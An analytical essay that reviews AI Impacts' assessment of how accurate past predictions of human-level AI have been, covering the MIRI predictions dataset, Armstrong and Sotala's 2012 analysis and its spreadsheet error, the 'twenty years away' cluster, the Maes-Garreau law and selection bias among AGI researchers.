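# AI Impacts' review of how accurate past AI predictions have been

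## What AI Impacts reviewed and what it concluded

Researchers have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive for about as long as computers have existed. Human-level AI, now usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that roughly matches human cognitive ability in all areas. A timeline prediction states or implies a date by which such AI will or will not exist. Alan Turing made a similar prediction in 1950, when he guessed that by 2000 machines would pass his test of humanlike conversation about 30 per cent of the time. Some of the dates that later forecasters gave for human-level AI have passed without it arriving, and people often conclude that AI forecasters have always promised too much and that today's forecasts should be trusted less.

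AI Impacts is a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what it might do. Katja Grace and Paul Christiano started it in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, which also paid for the collection of predictions that the group later used. AI Impacts also runs large surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports predictions that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023. The group's review of past predictions, *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, is older and much smaller. AI Impacts published it online on 4 June 2015 and last updated it on 24 November 2020, so it does not reflect later developments in AI.

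The review is short because AI Impacts builds its site in layers. Higher-level pages summarise the evidence on the pages below them, according to AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* (2017). The pages below this review cover the dataset, the people who make predictions and how predictions reach the public. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, relied heavily on this work for a 2016 report on AI timelines.

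### The verdict

AI Impacts judges individual predictions separately from the whole collection. Individual predictions must often be wrong by many decades, because the predicted dates differ by a century or so. If one researcher predicts 2030 and another predicts 2100, at least one of them will be wrong by 35 years or more. The collection might still be informative, because inaccurate predictions can centre on roughly the right date or, taken together, give reasonable probabilities for different decades.

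AI Impacts also thinks that predictions of human-level AI tend to be too early, by "roughly decades". This is partly because many predictions are voluntary statements, which give earlier dates than survey answers do; AI Impacts puts that difference at less than a decade in the median. Where the predictors come from groups selected for optimism, which here means expecting human-level AI sooner and not that its arrival would be good, it expects a difference of around two decades. Both figures are rough expectations. Nobody could measure the error directly, because human-level AI had not arrived. AI Impacts considered other possible causes, including the Maes-Garreau law, which claims that people date a hoped-for technology just before the end of their own expected lifetime, but did not count them as substantial. Its overall guess was that AI forecasts deserve less trust than many other sorts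 of forecast but may still be fairly informative.

The argument from contradiction is somewhat overstated because, as AI Impacts itself notes, predictors have meant different things by AI arriving, and two dates conflict only if they refer to the same event. The clearest example comes from Alexander Kruel's interviews about AI with researchers and others in 2011 and 2012. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, told him that AI "roughly as good as humans" would process information on roughly the same principles as people, but would not necessarily behave like them or match their abilities. Nils Nilsson, one of the early AI scientists, reframed the question as when AI could do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people. A machine might meet one of these standards decades before the other, so Wang and Nilsson could name very different years and both be right.

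Kruel let his interviewees explain their answers, which revealed a difference that a brief questionnaire would have missed. Predictors also mean different things when they predict a year. Some name the year when they think AI becomes more likely than not, and others name the year when they feel almost certain of it. Some of the century-wide spread in predictions therefore comes from people using the same words differently, though AI Impacts doesn't estimate how much.

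### Reasons for doubt that need no data

The review builds on earlier work by Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute and Kaj Sotala of MIRI. Before they looked at any dates, Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, asked whether forecasting AI is the sort of task at which experts do well. They drew on the psychologist James Shanteau, and on Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had studied where expert judgement holds up and where it fails. The features pair off like this:

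| Experts tend to do well when | Experts tend to do badly when |
|---|---|
| what they judge stays the same | what they judge keeps changing |
| they decide about things | they decide about behaviour |
| they agree on what they are looking at | they disagree on what they are looking at |
| the problem is fairly predictable | the problem is less predictable |
| people expect some errors | people expect few errors |
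| the task repeats | the task is unique |
| they get feedback | they get no feedback |
| objective analysis is possible | only subjective analysis is possible |
| the problem breaks into parts | the problem does not break into parts |
| decision aids are common | decision aids are rare |

Armstrong and Sotala judged that only one row clearly favours AI timelines, the one on whether people expect errors and allow for them. The lack of feedback concerned them most. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, and does so thousands of times in a career, while someone who said in 1990 that human-level AI would come in 2040 has made one guess, about a machine that has never existed, and doesn't yet know whether it was right. Experts can improve their position by breaking the problem into parts, building a model and checking it against data, or publishing interim predictions that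 can be checked sooner. Some had done so, but a surprising number had not. Armstrong and Sotala cite one of Armstrong's own predictions, from an unpublished 2007 manuscript, as an example of a date based only on the predictor's feelings.

They also distinguish grind from insight. Grind is progress through hard work and money, and people forecast it fairly well. Video game studios tend to announce release dates that are too optimistic but seldom wildly so, even though making a game takes a good deal of invention. Moore's law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, may be the extreme case, since the efforts of many engineers average out to a smooth curve. Insight means an idea nobody has had yet, and the authors saw little hope of predicting when one would come.

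This matters because forecasters often predict that AI will arrive when computers reach some estimate of the brain's capacity. That prediction relies on grind alone, so it works only if the forecaster has also shown that no new ideas are needed. Armstrong and Sotala found that forecasters often skipped that step. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied past AI forecasts in 2016 for Open Philanthropy, quotes John McCarthy, another founder of the field, as saying in 1977 that AI needed "conceptual breakthroughs" and would take "five to 500 years".

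Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, to illustrate an insight whose timing nobody could predict. Their only clue was that a problem so old was probably not about to be solved. They thought AI was harder to predict, because everyone knew what was missing for the hypothesis, whereas nobody could list the insights that AI might need.

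The Riemann Hypothesis was proved on 20 November 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge found the proof working with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In November 2025, 21 forecasters on Metaculus, a forecasting site, had a median predicted date of December 2059. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, said that forecasters were still predicting 2035 one week before the proof (quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz, 2026).

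So Armstrong and Sotala picked their example well, but the predicted dates were too late, whereas people usually criticize AI forecasters for predicting dates that are too early. If human-level AI depends on insight, that is a reason to widen the range of predicted dates in both directions, but no particular reason to shift it later.

AI Impacts grants that AI has several features of the fields where experts predict badly, but concludes little from this. It notes that experts predict some things poorly and others well, including the existence of the Higgs boson, the outcomes of chemical reactions and astronomical events, so it matters where AI falls in that range. AI Impacts says it has not investigated how accurate predictions are in the fields where experts do poorly, or whether AI is one of those fields.

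The reply is logically fair, but its examples support AI forecasting less than they seem to. Chemists can repeat reactions and observe the results, and astronomers can check a predicted eclipse against a clock, so both work largely under the conditions in the left-hand column. The Higgs boson is a better parallel because it was a single discovery, but physicists had a detailed theory that predicted the particle, and AI forecasters have had no theory of that quality. Physicists were also right that the particle existed, which is easier to predict than the year of its discovery. The reply therefore doesn't remove the doubt about AI forecasts, although the size of that doubt is unknown.

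### The predictions themselves

Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and gathered 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onwards. Armstrong and Sotala counted 95 of them as timeline predictions. The rest were about other questions, such as how AI would affect employment or whether it was possible at all.

*MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes how those 95 entries were then edited. AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeat predictions that the same person had made within ten years, entries that did not seem to be about general AI, and summary results of large surveys that the collectors had entered as if each were one person's view. It also added some predictions that the collectors had missed, which brought the total to about 65. The deleted entries are in the last sheet of the spreadsheet, most with a reason beside them,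 so readers can check the cuts.

AI Impacts also removed data collected in a biased way when it could not correct the bias. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives two examples of such bias. In the first, the futurist Ray Kurzweil publicly bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The original dataset included Kurzweil's prediction but left out Kapor's prediction that none would. In the second, someone had apparently asked a group whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors recorded only the "within 70 years" answers, which produced a cluster of predictions at 70 years because the question used that number, almost regardless of what the group as a whole believed.

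AI Impacts used other methods to address some of the same questions as Armstrong and Sotala, rather than rerunning their tests on the cleaned data. It did so because many of their findings rest on judging graphs by eye, and AI Impacts thought it might judge the graphs differently anyway.

### Turning a sentence into a year

People rarely state a prediction as a probability, so Armstrong gave each entry on the list a single "median" year. As Armstrong and Sotala describe it, he used the midpoint of a range, rounded down, or the stated year if the predictor had given it a 50 per cent chance. For a panel of experts, he used the median expert's date. If someone gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI, he used that date unadjusted. He had to use judgement for phrases such as "within thirty years", which could mean a range or an end date. AI Impacts points out that this method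 could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the two speakers probably meant much the same.

AI Impacts used two numbers instead of one to record predictions. The minimum probable year, or minPY, is the earliest year at which a statement implies that human-level AI is more likely than not. The maximum improbable year, or maxIY, is the latest year at which a statement implies that human-level AI is less likely than not. If someone says that AI will not be here by 2080, the maxIY is 2080 and there is no minPY, because the speaker has named no year by which AI becomes likely. If someone says that AI will arrive in about 2045, both numbers are 2045. With this scheme, AI Impacts could include a denial like Kapor's, which the original dataset had dropped.

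Neither number need be the year that the speaker really has in mind. Call that year *m*, the point at which the person thinks human-level AI is exactly as likely as not. To say that AI is likely by some year puts *m* at or before it, and to say that AI is unlikely by some year puts *m* at or after it. For any one consistent speaker, then:

maxIY ≤ *m* ≤ minPY

A person's minPY can be much later than the date by which they actually expect AI. Someone who says that AI will obviously exist before the year 3000 goes into the dataset with a minPY of 3000, but may expect it within decades. Likewise, someone who expects AI by 2020 but is asked about 2060 goes in at 2060. AI Impacts therefore warns that the real 50 per cent dates are earlier than the minPY dates shown in its graph.

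The readings give these results:

| Reading of the predictions | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's "median" year, original dataset | 2040 | 2030 |
| Armstrong's "median" year, edited dataset | 2046 | 2030 |
| minPY, edited dataset | 2067 | 2037 |
| maxIY, edited dataset | 2067 | 2033 |

AI Impacts calls its own means "fairly meaningless" because a few extreme dates can shift them a lot. In a set of 65 dates, changing one from 2030 to 3000 raises the mean by 15 years but barely changes the median. The medians are steadier: Armstrong's stayed at 2030 through all the editing, and reading the predictions differently moves the median by at most seven years. The closeness of the 2033 and 2037 medians is weaker evidence than it might seem, since every prediction like "in about 2045" puts the same year in both columns. None of these median dates has arrived yet.

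### Whose predictions they are

The reliability of the steady median depends on the sample, and Muehlhauser found that most of the 65 predictions came from a few small groups. The earliest AI scientists made five, all before 1971. Eighteen came from a fairly tight group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and discussed the future of technology with one another on mailing lists. Kruel's interviewees made another 23, bringing the total for the three groups to 46 of the 65, or about 70 per cent.

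The search may explain part of this. The collectors worked for MIRI, which created LessWrong, the discussion site where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Yudkowsky belonged to the mailing-list group. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other connections, such as in the machine learning community, might have found a rather different set of predictions. In his own reading he found several qualifying forecasts that were missing from the dataset. He also notes that the collectors assembled much of it without seeing the primary sources, and he had often found that secondary accounts on this subject did not match the originals. Armstrong described the list as "necessarily incomplete" in *AI timeline predictions*, the post that introduced it.

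The narrowness harms the aggregate more than it harms any single prediction. AI Impacts' hope for the aggregate depends at least partly on individual errors cancelling out, and they cancel poorly among people who have read one another's emails for years. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. But he asked them all much the same questions in 2011 and 2012, so over a third of the dataset reflects opinion from just those two years.

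The sample also includes few predictions from some periods. Muehlhauser counted only three individual predictions from between 1971 and 1992, a period that includes the commercial AI boom of the 1980s. Two were by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one was by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match an estimate of the brain's.

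## Predictions that failed, the twenty-year pattern and the Maes-Garreau law

By 2012, 15 of the 95 timeline predictions in the original dataset had failed, because their dates had passed without human-level AI arriving. According to Armstrong and Sotala, most of the 15 were made before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s, when the field lost funding and interest. The failure rate was 16 per cent of all the predictions, or 100 per cent of those that had come due, but neither figure measures how good the forecasters were.

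As long as human-level AI does not exist, a prediction of "AI by year X" is undecided until year X and has failed after it, however careful the forecaster was. By 2012, 15 such predictions had failed and the other 80 were still open. The count of 15 failures leaves out anyone who correctly said that AI would not arrive by 1990 or 2000. This omission is largest for the early decades. Armstrong points out in *AI timeline predictions* that many people then called AI impossible, and they don't appear on his graph because they named no date.

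A fair assessment of past AI predictions would count the sceptics' errors as well as the optimists'. Armstrong (2012), in the talk *How We're Predicting AI*, gives an early example of each. The researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which founded the field, expected to get close to AGI with a few months' work. Nine years later, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus claimed that AI had nearly reached the limit of its potential.

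Some failed predictions were also less wrong than the label suggests. Around 1960 the statistician I. J. Good guessed, in a passage that Open Philanthropy quotes, that a really useful artificial brain would take "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or roughly 13 to 30 years. That range ran out by about 1990. But his guess was conditional on someone building the machine within the next hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. Recording the guess as "20 years" omits that condition. Similarly, a forecaster who gives AI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2010 has not made a mistake if it doesn't arrive by then.

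There are still few forecasts that people can score. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### What the failures imply about current predictions

Armstrong and Sotala also plotted the horizon of each of the 15 failed predictions, meaning the number of years between when it was made and the date it names, and compared the graph with those for the rest of the data. They saw an "uncanny similarity" and inferred that recent predictions may well suffer from the same biases and errors as the old ones. Armstrong put it more strongly in his post, writing that it would be "extraordinarily unlikely" for well-informed modern experts to arrive at exactly the same distribution as their mistaken predecessors. In the talk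 he said only that the graphs looked quite similar, given how little data there was.

AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* rejects the inference, because failed predictions are not a fair sample of old predictions. Short ones fail first. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, three people make predictions: one says AI is 10 years away, one says 20 and one says 30. By the end of 2010, with no AI, the tally is:

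| Horizon | Predictions in the whole set | Failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 4 | 3 |
| 20 years | 4 | 2 |
| 30 years | 4 | 1 |

Half of the failed predictions had a ten-year horizon, compared with a third of all predictions in the set. People in 2010 were predicting exactly as people had in 1980, even though the failed predictions look more short-term.

Now suppose that the failures did have the same mix of horizons as the whole set. The ratio of ten- to twenty- to thirty-year predictions among the failures is 3 to 2 to 1, while the predictions from 1980, 1990 and 2000 include three at each horizon. For the whole set to match the failures, the forecasters of 2010 would have to add at least six ten-year and three twenty-year predictions, even if they added no thirty-year ones. A match would therefore suggest that forecasters' habits have changed. AI Impacts remarks that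 this would seem to be good news about present predictions, if the past ones were bad. That is optimistic, because the new habits could be just as bad.

The size of this distortion depends on how far apart the predictions were made. If a century separated each group of forecasters from the next, all the older predictions would have come due and the distortion would vanish. In the MIRI dataset, the typical horizon and the typical spacing are both around twenty years, so the distortion is serious. Armstrong noticed that none of the failed predictions had very long horizons, and said this was because nobody before the 1990s had predicted more than fifty years ahead. That explains why the failures include no century-long predictions, but not why mid-range ones are missing. A forty-year prediction made in 1980, for example, would be missing because it was still open in 2012.

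AI Impacts is right that the inference fails. The reverse inference, that a match shows changed habits, is also weak in practice, because Armstrong and Sotala judged the match by eye from 15 data points. Graphs with so few points can look alike even when the habits behind them differ considerably.

### Old and new predictions compared directly

A better test is to compare all the old predictions with all the new ones, whether or not they have failed. AI Impacts split its edited dataset at 2000 and compared, for each horizon, the share of people in each group who had predicted AI within that many years. The two shares never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. The correlation between a prediction's date and its horizon was 0.13. Later forecasters gave slightly longer horizons, but the date explains less than 2 per cent of the variation.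 The exception is a group of six predictions from before 1980, all with short horizons.

This test could have missed a large change. AI Impacts' breakdown by type of predictor has 18 predictions from before 2000 and 41 from later. With groups that small, a gap would have to be nearly 40 percentage points to be significant on a standard test (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test). Most of the predictions were also made within twenty years of one another, so the comparison is largely between the 1990s and the 2000s, and a large shift in opinion would be surprising.

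If horizons have stayed the same, AI Impacts counts this as only weak evidence that forecasters ignore the world, because some reasonable beliefs about AI also give the same horizon after time has passed. When people say "25 years" in both 1985 and 2005, for example, the predicted date moves from 2010 to 2030, and twenty years of research seem to have made no difference.

The simplest such belief is that the breakthrough has the same chance of happening each year. If that chance is 3 per cent, AI will more likely than not arrive within about 23 years. If it still hasn't arrived twenty years later, the same reasoning gives 23 years again. Similarly, a radioactive atom with a half-life of twenty years always has an even chance of lasting another twenty, however long it has lasted.

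This defence works for forecasters who think AI depends on an insight that could come at any time, though even they should revise the yearly chance as they learn more. Forecasters who expect AI when computers match the brain's capacity can't use it, because their horizon should shrink by about a year every year. Still, constant horizons across a whole dataset don't show that any one person kept moving the date, because the early and late predictions come mostly from different people.

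### "AI is always twenty years away"

A more specific complaint is that forecasters keep choosing horizons of about twenty years. Armstrong opened his talk with the prediction "AGI will be developed in 15 to 25 years" and asked the audience to guess who had made it. He said that various people had made it that year, the year before, and in other years going back more than a quarter of a century. Forecasters are suspected of choosing twenty years because it is near enough to make their work seem important, but far enough off that nobody can prove them wrong before they retire.

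Armstrong and Sotala found some support for this. They divided the predictions into 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, but the division rested on a misread spreadsheet column. In the larger group, 21 predictions (34 per cent) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, and in the smaller group 13 did (39 per cent). The error doesn't affect the total, which is 34 of 95, or 36 per cent. An even spread over 75 years would put about 13 per cent in any ten-year window, so the predictions do cluster in this range. But opinions on most questions cluster somewhere, and Armstrong and Sotala called the figure for the larger group "weak evidence" of a preference.

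The bump looks less striking in the edited data. Grace (2016) published Armstrong's new chart of that data in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*. It shows 36 per cent of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead, so the window had to be 50 per cent wider to capture the same share as before. The share was 54 per cent among AGI researchers, 27 per cent among other AI researchers and 13 per cent among people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Armstrong still saw a clear tendency in every group except the last, but called the data "incredibly sparse".

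AI Impacts accepts that there is weak evidence of predictions clustering around twenty years away but sees little evidence that a bias causes it. This caution is reasonable, because a shared belief in a date near 2030 would produce the same cluster as a habit of saying "twenty years". Kurzweil, for example, called his Turing test prediction for 2029 consistent. The horizon of a fixed prediction shrinks every year instead of staying at twenty, but anyone who recorded this one between 2004 and 2013, around when much of the dataset was made, would have counted it as 16 to 25 years away.

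One reader of Armstrong's post redrew his chart to emphasize the calendar dates, and thought the predictions clustered around periods such as 2000 and the 2020s and 2030s. Another reader objected that clusters in so few points would probably not recur in new data. Settling the question would require following the same forecasters for decades to see whether their predicted dates move later. The edited dataset is poorly suited to that because it omits repeat predictions made close together.

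Nevertheless, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, still cites the cluster as a finding, describing a "clear prevalence" of predictions 15 to 25 years out. That description fits the original count better than the edited one.

### The Maes-Garreau law

The other popular explanation for bad AI forecasts is that forecasters hope AI will save them from dying. In the early 1990s Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, noticed that some of her colleagues hoped to live indefinitely by copying their minds into computers. They expected a superhuman AI to develop the technology for this almost as soon as it was built, so they thought they only had to live until then.

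Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, later described a talk that Maes gave in 1993 at Ars Electronica, a festival in Linz, Austria. By his account, she collected every public prediction of mind uploading she could find, and each predicted date matched the year in which the predictor would turn seventy. Maes never wrote up the talk or kept the data, so Brooks's recollection is the main evidence. *Building Artificial Creatures* (Maes, 1993), in the festival's programme, describes a talk about computer-animated animals and doesn't mention uploading, though she may have spoken more than once.

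Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine based a law on the story in 2007, in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, an essay on his blog, The Technium. He named it after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed the same hope about other technologies. Kelly defined the Maes-Garreau point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true within the predictor's lifetime. His law is that "most favorable predictions about future technology will fall within" that point.

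Maes's colleagues supposedly predicted dates that fell just before their own deaths, but a prediction fits Kelly's law as he worded it if the date falls at any time before the predictor's death. His own evidence barely supports even this looser version. He charted the Singularity predictions he could find, and half of them put the event within the predictor's lifetime, assuming everyone lives to 100.

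Armstrong and Sotala tested the stricter version of the Maes-Garreau law, under which the predicted time until AI should fall by a year for each year of the predictor's age. If people expect to live to 80, a 30-year-old should say that AI is 50 years away, a 50-year-old should say 30 and a 70-year-old should say 10.

Armstrong and Sotala found 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy, and measured the gap between the predicted date and the expected death. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. They took this as evidence against the Maes-Garreau law, but gave no figure for what chance alone would produce. If, for example, the gaps were spread evenly from thirty years before death to thirty years after, about 18 per cent, or 10 of the 55, would fall within those five years, which is close to the 12 they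 found.

An even spread is a crude baseline, because predictions can cluster around the predictor's expected death for unrelated reasons. In an earlier version of the test, Sotala used 37 predictions, one per person, assumed a lifespan of 80, and listed every gap in the comments on Armstrong's post. The predicted dates ranged from 41 years before expected death to 184 years after. Six (16 per cent) were within five years of it and 14 (38 per cent) were within ten, which starts to look like a cluster. But the median horizon in AI Impacts' edited dataset is 30 years, so a 50-year-old who gives a typical answer lands on age 80 by coincidence. A commenter suggested the right comparison, which is to pair the ages and predictions at random and see how often the dates still fall within a lifetime.

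Figures in the same comments count against the looser law, which says that most predictions put AI within the predictor's lifetime. Of the 65 predictions that Sotala could check, 31 did. When he kept only each person's earliest prediction, 19 of 46 did.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a test that largely avoids the baseline problem by directly measuring the correlation between age and horizon. The correlation was -0.017, meaning that older people expected AI very slightly sooner, but this is practically zero, whereas the strict law implies a strongly negative correlation. AI Impacts concludes that the law is either very weak for human-level AI or hidden by some other effect. For instance, older researchers who remember earlier disappointments might have become more cautious, which would offset any wish to see AI before they die. A few extremely long horizons can also obscure a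 correlation in a dataset this small.

Surveys offer larger samples. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 machine learning researchers in 2016 and found that seniority, measured in years since the start of a PhD, did not predict timelines (p = 0.47). They analyzed the logarithm of each person's timeline, which limits the influence of extreme answers. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, found no significant effect of years since a first degree among nearly 300 researchers surveyed in 2019. The small effects in the two surveys went in opposite directions, with more senior people giving slightly later dates in 2016 and slightly earlier ones in 2019. Seniority is an imperfect proxy for age, and the median respondent in 2016 had been in the field for six years, so these samples probably contain few people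 near the end of their lives. But together with the earlier tests, the surveys make a strong Maes-Garreau effect on AI forecasts unlikely.

The law could still hold for the technologies that inspired it. AI Impacts suggests that fear of death should affect predictions of uploading or the Singularity more than predictions of human-level AI, because uploading or the Singularity might save the predictor's life and human-level AI would not do so directly. This is plausible, but the distinction is less clear for people like Maes's colleagues, who expected uploading to follow superhuman AI almost at once and so had a similar personal stake in predictions about AI. The tests combine such people with researchers who don't expect to be uploaded, so an effect limited to the first group could easily disappear in the average.

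AI Impacts also takes the failure of the Maes-Garreau law as some evidence against wishful thinking as a major influence on forecasts. If forecasters simply predicted what they wanted, we could learn little about AI from their dates, and the law is one of the easier forms of wishful thinking to check. This evidence is limited because people can want AI soon for reasons unrelated to death, such as money, curiosity or the success of their own research. Such a wish could make everyone's predicted dates ten years earlier, whatever their age, and leave the correlation between age and horizon at zero.

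To look for wishful thinking more generally, AI Impacts proposes checking whether people who expect human-level AI to be good for society also expect it sooner. The result would need careful interpretation, since people who fear AI may have their own reasons to think it is close. The 2016 and 2019 surveys already collected relevant data, as both asked researchers when they expected such AI and how good or bad they thought its effects would be.

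## Whether experts and public statements lean towards early dates

Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper also reported comparing experts with non-experts. It described the graphs of the two groups' horizons as "almost identical" and concluded that there seemed to be no such thing as an AI expert where timelines were concerned. AI Impacts' review lists this as a possible reason to distrust AI forecasts, but adds that the finding is in doubt, because Grace discovered in 2016 that the paper had never compared experts with non-experts.

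### The spreadsheet error

Grace found that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have eight labels for how a person had reached a prediction, such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". "Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who consulted their intuition and gave no further reasons, and non-experts who relied on what experts had said. Sixty-two entries had this label, the same as the number of experts in the paper, and the remaining 33 matched the number of non-experts.

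An AI researcher who argued for a date could count as a non-expert, while a journalist who repeated researchers' opinions could count as an expert. Kurzweil, Brooks, Moravec, Good and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber all appeared in both groups, since each had made more than one prediction. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter were among the non-experts, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the journalist Brad Darrach were among the experts. Grace counted only about ten obviously dubious entries of this kind, but she thought another 30 or so were dubious for other reasons.

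Armstrong and Sotala both agreed that they had made the mistake. They had actually shown that predictions based only on expert judgement look much like the other predictions, which is unsurprising because the same people made both kinds.

Sotala accepted Grace's correction in a post but argued that the paper's wider conclusion still stood, for reasons that don't depend on the misread column: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have failed, and psychologists would expect expertise to develop poorly in a field like this one. But the failed predictions are a poor measure of skill, and the other two reasons cast doubt on experts without showing whether they predict any better than laypeople.

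### How the groups differ

Grace did not have time to sort everyone into experts and non-experts, so she offered AI Impacts' four groups as the best available substitute. The groups are AGI researchers (who work directly on general intelligence), other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else. The table combines AI Impacts' median minPY (the year by which a statement implies that AI is more likely than not) with the horizons Armstrong calculated to replace the faulty graphs.

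| Group | Predictions since 2000 | Median minPY since 2000 | Horizon of 10–25 years, whole dataset | Horizon of 75 years or more, whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 6 | about 2030 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 6 | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

The median AGI researcher predicted human-level AI 18 years earlier than the median researcher elsewhere in AI, and 68 years earlier than the median person in the "other" group. In AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*, the gap between the two groups of researchers grows from about five years among the most optimistic members of each group to at least sixty among the least optimistic.

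These samples are tiny, though. Armstrong's percentages fit groups of 13, 22, 15 and 8 people, so the 13 per cent in the bottom row would be one person. AI Impacts found that for almost any date this century, the share of AGI researchers predicting AI by then was at least 20 percentage points higher than the share of other AI researchers. With 13 people in one group and 16 in the other, the largest gap would have to reach about 50 points to be significant on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test.

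AI Impacts also had not checked whether the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier, which would produce earlier dates even if everyone predicted the same number of years ahead. Armstrong's figures help address this because they count years from the date of each prediction. AGI researchers were still twice as likely as other AI researchers to predict 10 to 25 years.

### Selection or knowledge

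AI Impacts thinks much of the difference comes from who chooses to join each group. Its *Selection bias from optimistic experts* starts from the idea that a person's timeline depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on other things, such as general optimism or a view of how technology has developed in the past. People who already expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI, and AI researchers who think general intelligence is feasible soon are more likely to work on AGI. Experts will therefore give earlier dates than randomly chosen people with the same knowledge would.

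Suppose that 1,000 people know the same amount about AI, and that half of them think it is 30 years away and half think it is 90. If 10% of the first group and 2% of the second join the field, it will have 50 members who say 30 years and 10 who say 90. The median answer in a survey of the field would then be 30 years, even though the original 1,000 were evenly split and nobody learned anything by joining. The 940 people outside the field would still be almost evenly split, with 450 saying 30 years and 490 saying 90. This is why AI Impacts assigns most of the bias to the small, selected group and little to the large group it came from.

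Selection skews the combined predictions because some groups supply more of them than their size warrants. AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements since 2000, and 80 per cent of the surveys that AI Impacts had recorded were aimed at them. About half of those surveys targeted AGI researchers in particular. AI Impacts therefore expects the combined predictions to be too early by roughly decades. It does not apply this expectation to forecasts made with an explicit procedure that others can check for bias, but it thinks most AI forecasts depend heavily on personal judgement.

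These gaps would also appear if the insiders simply knew more. Someone who has spent years on general intelligence may have noticed a route to it that someone who writes software for reading mammograms has not. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as the explanation, and that wishful thinking or the planning fallacy (underestimating how long one's own projects will take) could also contribute. So the gaps are consistent with a selection bias but can't establish one. The argument about who enters the field supports that bias better. It is plausible without any data, but it doesn't give the size of the bias in years.

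AI Impacts treats the gaps between groups' predictions as a probable upper limit on selection bias. The gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and everyone else. AI Impacts reasons that several things could make insiders predict earlier dates and few could make them predict later ones. But it also says expertise could make predictions either earlier or later. If knowing the technical obstacles makes researchers more cautious, their expertise offsets part of the selection bias, which could then be larger than the gap.

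### Comparisons with larger samples

The widest gap is between AI researchers and others, but it depends on six people, and a much larger survey found the opposite. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) asked 200 authors from leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and over 500 readers of the news site The Conversation when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median dates for a 50 per cent chance of this were 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the robotics experts and 2039 for the readers.

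Walsh's readers were not a random sample of the public. They reached the survey through an article about an AI beating top poker players, which could have attracted people already impressed by AI, and 85 per cent had a degree. But other surveys also suggest that the public generally expects advanced AI earlier than technical experts do. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) cites work published between 2018 and 2024 in support of this view.

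Which groups predict earlier dates can also depend on the question. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success by 2030, while the median member of the public said 2037. Superforecasters, who have strong records on other forecasting questions, said 2028.

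None of this refutes the selection argument, because that argument compares experts with equally well-informed outsiders, and newspaper readers are less well informed. But it removes the reason for thinking that AI researchers as a whole give dates several decades earlier than other people do.

The evidence for a gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers is stronger, though the gap is smaller in a larger sample. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. People who had attended AGI conferences gave a median of 2040 for a 50 per cent chance of AI that could do most human jobs. The median was 2050 for both the most-cited AI authors and members of a Greek AI association, and 2048 for attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI. The AGI group's median was therefore eight to ten years earlier than the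 others, about half the gap in the MIRI dataset.

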